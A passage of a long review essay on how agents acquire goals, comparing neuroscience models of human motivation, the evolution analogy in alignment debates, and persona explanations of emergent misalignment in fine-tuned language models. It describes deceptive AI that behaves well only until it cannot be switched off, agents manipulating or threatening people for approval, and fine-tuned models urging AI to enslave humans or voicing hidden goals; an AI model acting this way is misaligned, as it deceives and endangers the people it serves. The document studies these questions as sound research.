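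Hubinger and colleagues had no experiments on which outcome is most likely, and their arguments favour different outcomes. A deceptive system has to use computation to look for chances to act on its own objective, which is a disadvantage when computation is limited. But a system that can look up the training objective in its surroundings doesn't have to store a full description of it, so pointing and deception may require simpler networks than internalisation does. Their analysis, which they called speculative, also leaves open how learning builds an objective, and several alignment researchers have looked to the human brain for an answer.

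### From a first bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes's explanation of the salt-deprived rats belongs to a model of motivation with three main parts. The cortex learns a model of the world, mostly by predicting the next sensory input, and uses it to produce thoughts, including plans. A large set of predictors then uses the current thought to predict what innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem are about to do, such as trigger salivation or release a stress hormone. Those circuits combine the predictions with their own information about pain, hunger and taste to evaluate the thought. If the evaluation is good, the thought persists and can lead to action; otherwise, another thought replaces it.

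The predictors solve a problem for any theory in which genes shape goals. Each brain forms its own concept of cake, so genes can't contain an instruction that refers to that concept. But genes can build a circuit that responds to sweetness, and a predictor can learn which thoughts tend to come before that response.

Byrnes's main example is eating *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake covered in marzipan, for the first time. As he lifts the first forkful, he might say that it will be delicious, but his predictors forecast only mild pleasure. The taste signals go to the cortex and, separately, to the brainstem, where innate circuits react much more strongly than forecast. The difference corrects the predictors, and because he was thinking about eating this cake at the time, they will forecast more pleasure when he has the same thought in future.

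Two years later, this forecast can start a plan. An idle thought about the cake sometimes leads to a rough plan for getting some, which sometimes leads to a decision and then to lifting a forkful to the mouth. Value spreads back along this series much as it spread from the meal to the light and then the bell. Byrnes thinks that people learn the general pattern very early in life, so the whole series becomes attractive as soon as a new food tastes good. If the idle thought is worth 2, a workable plan 5 and a call to the bakery 7, each step towards the cake feels like an improvement, and drifting back into a daydream feels like a loss.

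An earlier version of this explanation relied on how strongly each thought activates the idea of eating the cake. A reader pointed out that vividly imagining the cake surely activates that idea more than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, but only the second is likely to produce a cake. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the account in January 2026. He now says that the brain must have some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, but he leaves open what it is and admits that his account of this step isn't rigorous. The model explains why the cake becomes attractive more convincingly than it explains how people manage to plan for it.

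Byrnes clearly defends the view that agents attach the drives they already have to new situations. He holds that all human goals come ultimately from fairly simple innate circuits, although the route can be convoluted. A desire for cake is an easy case because the taste circuits are relatively well understood. But he says nobody knows which innate circuits make him sometimes feel like doing a silly dance in front of a mirror. For goals like that one, he is predicting what neuroscientists will eventually find.

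Byrnes's own wish to act with integrity is a harder case. He thinks it came from social drives and the situations he has been in, but he now feels some pull towards integrity even when he is sure nobody would catch him. Allport would have called this functional autonomy. In Byrnes's model, though, it is a learned value that later experience can still change.

### Shards, and what twins inherit

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different picture, called shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In their example, a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink from it. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity led to the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice it can see. Later rewards strengthen turning round to find juice, or toddling to the kitchen. Eventually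 the child has a collection of these influences, which favour plans that end in juice.

These influences steer the child toward juice rather than reward. If the child later learned about a device that could stimulate their reward circuits directly, nothing about the juice shard would lead them to use it, since it formed around juice. Turner argues that the same holds for artificial agents, in that reward changes how an agent thinks, and the agent may or may not come to want reward itself.

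Shards also depend on context. Someone may jump into a pond to save a drowning child but do little for a child in danger overseas, because the tendency to help formed around people close by. Once a value exists, it can also affect what the person learns next. A parent who cares about their family may refuse to try heroin because it would be rewarding enough to change what they care about. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for a similar reason. Like Solomon's dogs, these people never have the experience that would change them, but they avoid it deliberately.

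Shard theory is therefore closer to the new-content account than Byrnes's model is, because the reward function explains where a value came from but isn't what the value is about. But a shard behaves like a stored value unless the person protects it. If juice started to make the child sick, the juice shard would presumably weaken.

Turner also argued in 2022 that genes can't directly specify most human values, because they have no access to the concepts a brain will learn. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that evolution could build on circuits that simpler animals already had for managing food, mates and the state of the body. He said newer parts of the brain could connect to these circuits through internal bodily signals. Turner found this plausible, but didn't see how it would make it much easier for genes to specify love for one's family.

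Byrnes's main objection to shard theory comes from research on heredity. If values depend on which events reinforced what, and in what order, then people who grow up in different homes should have lastingly different values. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in personality and religiousness as identical twins raised together. For personality, the correlations were around 0.5 in both groups. Byrnes infers that people keep learning all their lives, so their values depend on their innate rewards and current surroundings.

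This is good evidence against the idea that a child's home permanently fixes its temperament. It is weaker evidence against shard theory as a whole, because with a correlation of 0.5, much of the difference between twins could come from events that happened to only one of them, although some of it is measurement error. The questionnaires also measure general tendencies more than particular goals. Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr, a pair in the same research project, were separated as babies. Yufe grew up Jewish in Trinidad and later worked on a kibbutz in Israel, while Stöhr grew up in Nazi Germany and joined the Hitler Youth. The brothers had similar temperaments and some strikingly similar habits.

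Byrnes accepts this kind of limit. He writes that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon rainforest, the twin would probably have had quite different goals. Genes may predict how determined and sociable a person will be much better than they predict which cause that person will join.

### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, gives drives a smaller role than Byrnes does. In 2023 he argued that human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language and culture, and that these concepts are only loosely connected to innate drives.

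He starts by observing that hunger, cold and pain guide behaviour strongly but seldom trouble people in rich countries for long. Once people have met these needs, their innate rewards leave most of their choices about how to spend the day open. Meanwhile, the cortex has been learning to predict what people say, much as a language model does. Because people constantly talk about right and wrong, concepts such as justice and loyalty become prominent in what it learns, even before they can motivate behaviour.

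Millidge suggests two ways these concepts could come to guide action. First, a person can ask what somebody in their position *should* do and answer from their knowledge of the world, without predicting reward. Second, the cortex sends signals to the regions that release dopamine, and Millidge thinks these signals can themselves act as rewards. A person could then find it rewarding to act justly, and this reward would train them to think about justice more.

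The second suggestion is a clear version of the new-content account, because a learned concept becomes a source of reward. His evidence for it is thin. He notes that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one, and concludes that the cortex can override a misplaced reaction from older parts of the brain. Even if it can, cancelling an innate fear is very different from creating a new reward. Byrnes also suspects that the innate snake detector responds mainly to slithering, in which case a photograph wouldn't trigger it and there would be nothing to override. He says he can't prove this, partly because most experiments on fear of snakes have used still pictures.

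Millidge also thinks value spreads between concepts that people often hear together. Someone who supports one policy and often hears it mentioned with an unrelated one may come to support both. This could explain why political opinions cluster even when they have no logical connection, and why repetition works as propaganda. But people might also adopt their allies' opinions to fit in. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by varying who mentions the policies together. If association is enough, the effect should also appear when the speakers are strangers or opponents.

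Kulveit welcomed Millidge's attempt but thought it left out too much. Evolution had to make people seek status and mates as well as food, so their drives don't stop when they are warm and fed. He also suggested that values expressed in words often take over a deeper drive and redirect it. In his example, somebody who already feels compassion encounters effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They use its ideas to analyse their caring and conclude that the best way to care about others is to help the movement grow.

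Millidge replied that this is certainly true of people, and that an outside goal can motivate someone only by channelling a motivation they already have. He agreed that gaining status is directly rewarding, but added that what earns it depends on what the people around you value. This position is much closer to drive mapping than his original argument was. In this version, drives supply the motivation and culture determines what it is directed toward, which roughly matches the evidence from separated twins.

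The two sides still disagree about how much culture can shape people's values. In a later discussion with Byrnes, a defender of the cultural view pointed out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and hardly anyone objected to slavery. On this view, modern concern for distant strangers comes more from ideas than from instinct. Byrnes answered that innate drives pull people towards many things, including compassion, spite and power over others, and that every social movement draws on at least one of these drives.

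The leaves are a good example, but Byrnes's list of drives, like Maslow's, is long enough to cover almost any cause people do take up.

Byrnes makes a more testable claim about how people absorb culture. He argues that they copy selectively, mostly from people they admire, whereas a language model learns from whatever text it has to predict. If he is right, someone who repeatedly hears a value expressed by people they don't admire should learn a lot about it without coming to share it.

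### Learned reactions that confirm themselves

Although Byrnes traces every goal to innate circuits, his model allows some learned reactions to resist extinction. Normally the innate circuits correct the predictors, but when the circuits have no information of their own, they may act on the forecast. For example, someone who has learned to fear spiders might see a harmless one in the garden. The predictor forecasts a fear reaction of 9 and the brainstem produces a 9. The prediction error is zero, so the fear can survive any number of encounters with harmless spiders.

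The calculation is the same as for a token that has become a source of reward. Unlike Solomon's dogs, a person with a self-confirming fear could stay in the feared situation without unlearning the fear. But the loop can't be perfect, because gradual exposure to what people fear often reduces phobias. The fear that persists is an old motive attached to a learned object.

Byrnes thinks compassion may work in a related way. In his sketch, innate detectors for faces, voices and touch signal that another person is present, and a predictor uses those signals to learn to recognize thoughts about people. When nobody is there, it stops learning but still responds to them. Byrnes imagines being offered personal benefits to hurt aliens who live too far away to ever affect him. They have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off the innate detectors even if he met them. He would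 still find the thought of their suffering unpleasant, and he wouldn't learn to stop minding just because there were no consequences.

If this is right, learning determines part of the human reward function, because experience determines which beings can cause the innate displeasure. One commenter objected that at least a few per cent of people would keep accepting the offer, and that the risk of punishment explains more good behaviour than compassion does. Byrnes agreed, and said he was claiming only that such kindness is possible. In July 2026 he added that this pause in learning is not central to explaining why people are kind, and referred readers to his newer work on social drives.

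He had introduced the pause in 2025 as part of a broader problem for designers of agents that keep learning after release. If reward keeps shaping such an agent's desires, they will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An agent rewarded for human approval might find that threatening people's families is an effective way to get it. If the shaping stops early, the agent's desires depend on what it happened to experience first, and they may apply to new situations in unexpected ways.

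Byrnes has considered a proposal to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained agent, make the agent strongly desire it, and prevent later learning from weakening that desire. This would deliberately give the agent a goal with new content. He has become more pessimistic about it, because people consult their own feelings when they decide whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, and an agent without human social drives would have only its learned associations. Others think he underrates current language models, which already make reasonable moral judgements about many unfamiliar cases.

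On this view, the two accounts of motivation partly describe different amounts of learning. The longer reward keeps correcting an agent's desires, the better we can predict them from its reward function. If correction stops, or the agent manages to avoid it, the agent's history matters more. People seem to fall in between, since they keep learning but also choose many of the experiences they learn from.

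### Can reflection overrule a drive?

In Byrnes's model, when someone who feels sick thinks of ordering a cake for next week, the thought leads to a forecast of eating it, and the innate circuits respond negatively to that forecast because of the nausea. The person may still order the cake because its learned value is high enough, or because reflection adds another motive, the pleasure of thinking of themselves as someone who plans sensibly.

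Byrnes therefore rejects the common picture of reason struggling against instinct. A hunger striker may feel that the urge to eat is an intrusion and the wish for freedom is their true self, but Byrnes traces both to innate drives. He suspects that many of people's wishes about their own desires come from a drive for social status. He borrows the writer Scott Alexander's example of someone who sincerely intends to learn Swahili and never does, because they enjoy the thought of studying it but dislike studying it.

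In late 2025 Byrnes developed this idea in his work on social drives. He distinguishes a reward for other people's happiness from a reward for their approval, and proposes that imagining approval can trigger the approval reward. A person could then take pride in private honesty because people they admire *would* approve. This might also explain why Allport's craftsman works carefully even when nobody praises him.

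But it makes the approval explanation much harder to test, because the reward remains even when the real audience is gone. Supporters would need to show that private honesty depends on whom a person admires. If a woman learned her standards from a mentor and later lost all respect for him, those standards should weaken unless someone else she admires shares them.

Millidge treats reflection as more independent. He thinks people can learn to plan around their values, and that many would like deliberate planning to control more of what they do. Kulveit doubts this and guesses that many people, including some of the cleverest, would rather be more spontaneous.

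Another commenter on Byrnes's 2025 argument thought that better planning would make short-term motives less important. In his example, a commuter's quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The smell puts the commuter off walking there but not off wearing a mask, so he can keep to his route. If an artificial agent disliked misleading people in the same way and was good at planning, it might look for ways to mislead them that didn't trigger the dislike. That would depend on whether the agent disliked only the immediate experience or also cared about remaining honest in future.

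Seth Herd's 2025 essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals*, applies the question to agents built on language models. Current assistants mostly work on the task they are given and seldom think at length about their goals. Herd expects that to change as developers give them better reasoning and lasting memory. An agent has a practical reason to work out what it is ultimately trying to do, because training leaves it with several tendencies that may conflict and its instructions can be vague. It might reach a conclusion its developers didn't intend, remember it, and act on it in everything it did afterwards.

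None of this requires a new reward. A defender of drive mapping can still argue, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century, that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, so the agent must be acting on something it already wanted. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a developer much if the agent's existing tendencies could support several different conclusions. Rigoli's Alexander could pursue conquest for decades and give it up on the day he reconsidered, and an agent's record before it reflects may be just as poor a guide to what it will do afterward. Before releasing an agent, developers could check for this by having it reason at length about its goals and comparing its choices before and after that reasoning.

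## Whether old drives keep behaviour stable in a new world, since 2022

Alignment researchers disagree about whether human behaviour has stayed much the same since people began farming, and about what the answer implies for artificial agents. Innate drives probably haven't changed much in that time, so if Byrnes is right that every human goal comes from them, one might expect behaviour to have changed little too.

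Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to wipe out humanity unless its development stops, have used human history as a warning since 2022. Natural selection spreads genes that lead to more copies of themselves, whether through an animal's own offspring or through its relatives'. Biologists measure this success as inclusive genetic fitness, which hardly anyone tries to maximise. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who cared about spreading his genes would pay the bank. Most tyrants didn't try to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. People want sex, fame, power and families, which used to lead to more descendants. An AI trained to be kind might likewise end up wanting things that coincided with kindness only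 during training.

Many people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment in which doctors can replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that prevents every illness. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted to have it done, which suggests that parents care about their children and not about their genes. Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that spread your genes as efficiently as possible. He separates the claim that people don't maximise fitness, which he thinks should be uncontroversial, from the claim that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would create a bad future, and the thought experiments support only the first claim.

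### What selection selected

Kaj Sotala replied in 2023 that selection never had a single target to miss. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. The gene for lightness makes up 60 per cent of the relevant genes at first, and 67.5 per cent in the next generation, after he has chosen which moths may breed. Each copy of the light gene leaves 45 copies on average, compared with 32.5 for each copy of the dark gene. These averages are the two genes' fitness, but it would be odd to say that he is breeding for fitness, because he is choosing moths for lightness and fitness measures how strongly he favours it. In nature the favoured trait can also change. Dark peppered moths became common when soot darkened English cities, because birds overlooked them, and light ones returned when the air cleared.

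One critic answered that the breeder, unlike the birds, picks a colour first and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. In nature, a colour spreads *because* it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any colour does.

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* argues that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity may do extremely well by this standard if it spreads to other stars. Commenters objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of a population, even if they drive it to extinction. Another commenter pointed out that selection in animals has only ever favoured genes made of DNA, so history can't show whether descendants without DNA would count as a success or a failure. This seems right, and it makes the thought experiment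 about DNA less decisive. Soares accepts that evolution has no definite wishes, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might find human wishes just as indefinite.

### Contraception and older ways of limiting families

The more useful part of Sotala's reply is that a desire for sex was never enough for people to leave descendants, because a baby dies unless somebody looks after it for years. He argues that selection therefore also gave people desires to have children and care for them, and that most people still have these desires. In a 2022 study he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

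Sotala also argues that people have always weighed having children against other things they want, and that contraception continues this. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and anthropologists who lived with the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work from a young age.

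Commenters replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and exhausting, and that low birth rates are starting to shrink the populations of many rich countries, which didn't happen to foragers. A crude calculation is consistent with both views. Suppose a couple value sex at 5, raising a child at 4, freedom from childcare at 3 and a pregnancy at −2.

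| What they do | Value to the couple |
|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 |
| Have a child and raise it | 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 |
| Have a child and don't raise it | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 |
| Use contraception | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Without contraception, the couple raise the child, unless a hard year makes raising it worth 2 less. Once contraception is available, they choose it even in a good year. Their behaviour changes because contraception avoids a loss that infanticide didn't, and Sotala is right that this doesn't require any change in their motives. A couple who valued raising a child at 6 would still have one, so the same invention can change what some couples do without affecting others.

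Sperm banks are a harder case for Sotala. One commenter noted that some donors have hundreds of children with almost no effort, yet nearly every other man ignores the opportunity. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks while human drives were evolving, so selection could not have favoured donating. This explains why most men don't donate, but it also implies that people with drives suited to old conditions can miss an enormous opportunity to have children in new ones.

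### Smallpox and the weak and strong claims

In the discussion that followed, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution, accepting the weak one and rejecting the strong one. The weak version is that a drive keeps operating as it always did, regardless of the purpose of the process that produced it, so behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions. The strong version is that human history gives good reason to expect a catastrophic shift that leaves the original aim barely recognisable.

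The critic who had objected to the moth example thought the weak claim was the whole argument and was worrying enough. He agreed that no new human drives had appeared, but argued that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to breathe hardly differs from breathing, while people have to work out for themselves how to act on curiosity, altruism or fear of death. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a couple of centuries, people developed vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. They had only found a new way to act on old concerns, though an outside observer might have thought they had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

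The critic worries that an AI, like the deceptive systems Hubinger described, might make people happy only while they can switch it off. Once they can't, it could kill them to pursue the goals it had all along.

Sotala replied that earlier people would have understood the motive behind the campaign against smallpox. If you told them about sorcerers who worked for years to destroy a disease for ever, they might only wonder why the sorcerers bothered to help other tribes. A warrior from a tribe that prized killing its neighbours might find modern office life disgusting, but Sotala thinks much of this disgust comes from learned ways of getting love, respect and power, and that the warrior could come to accept new ones.

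The view that people attach old drives to new situations is a good answer to the claim that human motives have become unrecognisable, but it doesn't make behaviour much easier to predict. A Babylonian general could have understood why someone would want to destroy an enemy's city, but he couldn't have foreseen the atomic bomb. People can also recognise a motive without welcoming its results. They were glad to be rid of smallpox because they shared the desire behind the campaign, not just because they recognised it.

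Recognition across the centuries also depends on both sides having the same drives, and an AI may not share ours. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could investigate its surroundings without anything like human curiosity, by estimating how useful each piece of information is likely to be. They add that human curiosity is poorly suited to modern science. People once found it satisfying to hear that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, but the mathematical explanation of lightning often bores students, even though it is far more useful.

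### Giant eggs and beer bottles

An old drive can produce a strange new result without any planning. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a shore bird, would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it provokes a stronger response than the natural one. A preference for bigger eggs probably did no harm when every egg in the nest was real, so there was no selection pressure to set an upper limit.

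In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass that resembled the pattern on a female's back. One male kept trying while ants attacked him. His drive hadn't changed, and he hadn't learned a new goal. To predict his behaviour, someone would have needed to know which colours and textures aroused the drive, not just that he desired females.

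Sweet food may be the nearest human equivalent. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now leads people to eat enough sugar to make themselves ill. Yudkowsky and Soares use the artificial sweetener sucralose as an example of how a taste can stop serving the purpose it evolved for. But *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* suggests that sucralose partly corrects an earlier problem, because it lets people enjoy sweetness without the calories, and obesity harms health and fertility. Unlike the beetle, people can notice that one desire is interfering with another, such as the desire to stay healthy, and invent something that serves both.

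People also reject some substitutes altogether. A reader of dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, a blog post about the argument from evolution, observed that most people would happily eat sweets without calories but would be horrified by a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child. The reader guessed that humans have evolved a general resistance to such substitutes. A simpler explanation is that parents want their child to exist and do well, and no pill can achieve that. If so, it is harder for a fake to satisfy a goal about something in the world than to trigger a response to a colour or a taste.

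### Does the drive for status still work?

Dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue seven aims that would have helped their ancestors to reproduce. Status got 10 out of 10, bodily needs 9.5 and safety 9. Finding a mate and keeping one got 8 each, parenting 7, and friends and family 6. The average is 8.2, although dynomight admits to making the numbers up. By these scores, the individual drives have survived very well, but together they no longer lead people to have as many descendants as they could; one Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 children.

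Even if the scores were accurate, they would measure how much people want these things, not whether they still pursue them in the same way. Status is the clearest example. Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that people recognise and pursue status whether it depends on money, military success or how often other scientists cite them. Some follow career plans for decades to get it. The drive has lasted, but nobody could have predicted from it that people would pursue careers in particle physics.

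Tyre later withdrew some of his optimism about alignment and made the narrower point that evolution can apparently make people pursue something quite abstract. People seek status even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. He had once believed that evolution could only make people want things close to what they sense, such as sweetness or smooth skin. That belief fits the fact that a man may find a woman just as attractive after learning that she is infertile.

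Tyre himself raised the best objection, that we may be calling "status" whatever people turned out to pursue. A reviewer of his post noted that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but learning this hadn't made him want to be groomed. Psychologists would have to define status, for example as the respect of others in one's community, before looking at what people seek. Byrnes suggests a case that could then separate the explanations. He thinks the drive starts with other people's reactions in face-to-face meetings and spreads to similar situations, so people might become hooked on digital friends that flatter them. If they did, and stopped caring what their neighbours thought, the drive would have been for signs of approval, and the flattering program would be an exaggerated version of those signs, like the giant egg that a bird prefers to its own.

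### Evolution and lifetime learning

The argument from evolution is mostly about how selection produces drives, while the dispute over new goals is about what an animal with those drives learns to want. As with Ackley and Littman's creatures, selection shapes each animal's reward function, brain structure and way of learning over generations, and the animal then learns under that reward function. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning. When they die, everything they learned is lost, and selection has only slightly changed which traits are common in the next generation.

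A couple who use contraception have departed from what selection favoured, but they may be following their own reward function perfectly. Their choice is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that learning can create motives independent of drives. Singh and colleagues found in their simulations that a gap between drives and fitness isn't a sign of bad design.

*Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that training a network is in some ways more like learning than like evolution. Developers choose the network's structure and learning rule, and training then repeatedly adjusts the network itself. But the comparison with learning isn't exact, because an animal starts life with drives that evolution gave it, while a new network has none. Training has to produce whatever will serve the same function in the network.

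In *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sotala compares AI training to selective breeding. A breeder can keep selecting for the same trait, and Sotala expects AI to keep doing what its developers selected it for because they can likewise hold their standard constant. A critic doubted that training is so constant, since a program learning Go may be rewarded for a trick that beats weak opponents only until its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala replied that the program still always has to end up with more territory than its opponent.

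He is right about Go, where the rules define winning in every possible position. A constant standard helps much less when developers can apply it only to the situations they test, as with the coin that was always at the end of the level. A breeder who wants dogs that are gentle with children, but sees them only with adults, may get dogs that are gentle only with adults.

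## What training adds to language models, since 2022

A new network has no drives, but it acquires plenty of tendencies in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers turn this language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. Post-training may only strengthen some of the model's existing tendencies and attach them to new situations, or it may add new motives.

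The closest counterpart of a drive in a language model is a disposition that researchers can measure before the training step they want to explain, such as a preference the model picked up from text or a kind of character it tends to portray. Post-training can instill a habit of honesty, which then counts as an existing disposition for any later training.

We have to apply this definition strictly. A model that can write a convincing poisoner isn't necessarily disposed to poison anyone, just as Agatha Christie wasn't. The training text contains characters of nearly every kind, so we can find one to fit almost any behaviour. Unless there is separate evidence that the character is producing the behaviour, finding a match explains as little as adding another instinct to McDougall's list.

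### Assistants as characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of the view that agents attach the drives they already have to new situations. All three authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that predicting what people write requires some grasp of what those people believe and want, so pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters. In their account, post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. They cite versions of the idea going back to 2022. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that he also thinks most of the sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in current models works through such characters.

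Some of the evidence is anecdotal. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-finished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". It seems unlikely that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a cliché of stories and essays about AI taking over the world.

Marks and colleagues accept that training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, since networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. They think this is less likely in a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals, because adapting that ability takes a smaller change than building a new one.

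### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for help with Python code and an answer that included a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

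*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The code presented as educational had the same security flaws, so learning to write insecure code can't by itself explain the hostility.

Marks and colleagues explain the results as an inference about what sort of character would write such answers. The rule for updating odds that could account for Garcia's sick rats illustrates this. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is generally malicious rather than helpful, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to insert a security hole. Three examples make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1. An assistant that sabotages Python code but otherwise behaves decently would explain the examples equally well, but such characters rarely appear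 in text. If this one starts out 1,000 times less likely than the malicious one, it is still 1,000 times less likely after the examples. When a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so such examples don't change the odds.

Fine-tuning a network isn't literally this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that all fine-tuning works this way. The picture does fit a later experiment by Evans's team, in which the training examples contained no bad behaviour. They were 90 facts about a person's life, such as a favourite composer and a favourite soup, all true of Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned model said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, though the researchers had kept politics out of the examples.

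### A villain inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a misaligned persona inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity down into components called features, many of which people can interpret. They trained the tool on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, then compared the model's features before and after it learned to give bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most and tested each by steering, which means artificially adding the feature to the model's activity.

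Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment without showing the model any bad answers to imitate. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a program that gave higher scores to inaccurate advice. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

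*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. If so, the same fine-tuning should have little effect on a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7 per cent on their measure of misalignment, because of problems in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Loss of safety training therefore can't be the main cause, although the fine-tuning could still have eroded other parts of post-training.

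*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects more generally that such explanations rest on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. Someone who searches through enough features for one that looks villainous may well find it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran a useful check in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. They then chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions looked relevant, from among those that had changed most. In three of the models, they compared these with 50 random features from the same pool.

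| Model | Misaligned answers, chosen features | Misaligned answers, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3% | 0.20% |

These are averages over all the features in each group. The descriptions clearly carry some information, but only a fifth of the chosen features produced any misalignment. Steering with the most powerful feature, found in the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, well above the rate after fine-tuning. However, the features that were best at producing misalignment weren't always good at removing it, which makes it less likely that a single villain persona explains every case.

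Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains and domination, as we would expect if the features came from pre-training. Fine-tuning the models on these pages didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A supporter of the persona view can say that villainous answers from the Assistant are evidence about its character in a way that stories about villains are not. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the phrasing of machine-written text, which the persona view wouldn't predict.

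Most of these studies identify the important features only after fine-tuning has changed them. A measurement made beforehand would be better evidence of an existing disposition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that it could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Even activity from models that had only been pre-trained could predict this. This is close to the kind of evidence needed to support an explanation based on drives, but predicting which questions will get bad answers is easier than predicting what motive a new kind of training will produce.

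### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. To do so, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model drifted towards general misalignment. The generally misaligned version fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the network and was less sensitive to random disturbance. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no run that fitted the narrow examples equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved on other subjects.

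Harmless examples in the training data can narrow the change, though. Evans described to Qureshi a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. A model fine-tuned on these recipes gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The safe recipes are evidence against a generally malicious assistant, so the best explanation becomes a stranger character who is dangerous only on topics related to the sea.

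A small amount of further training can also remove nearly all of this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of good health advice left 0.5 per cent misaligned. These results are easier to explain if the original training only strengthened one existing character and weakened another than if it built a new motive from scratch.

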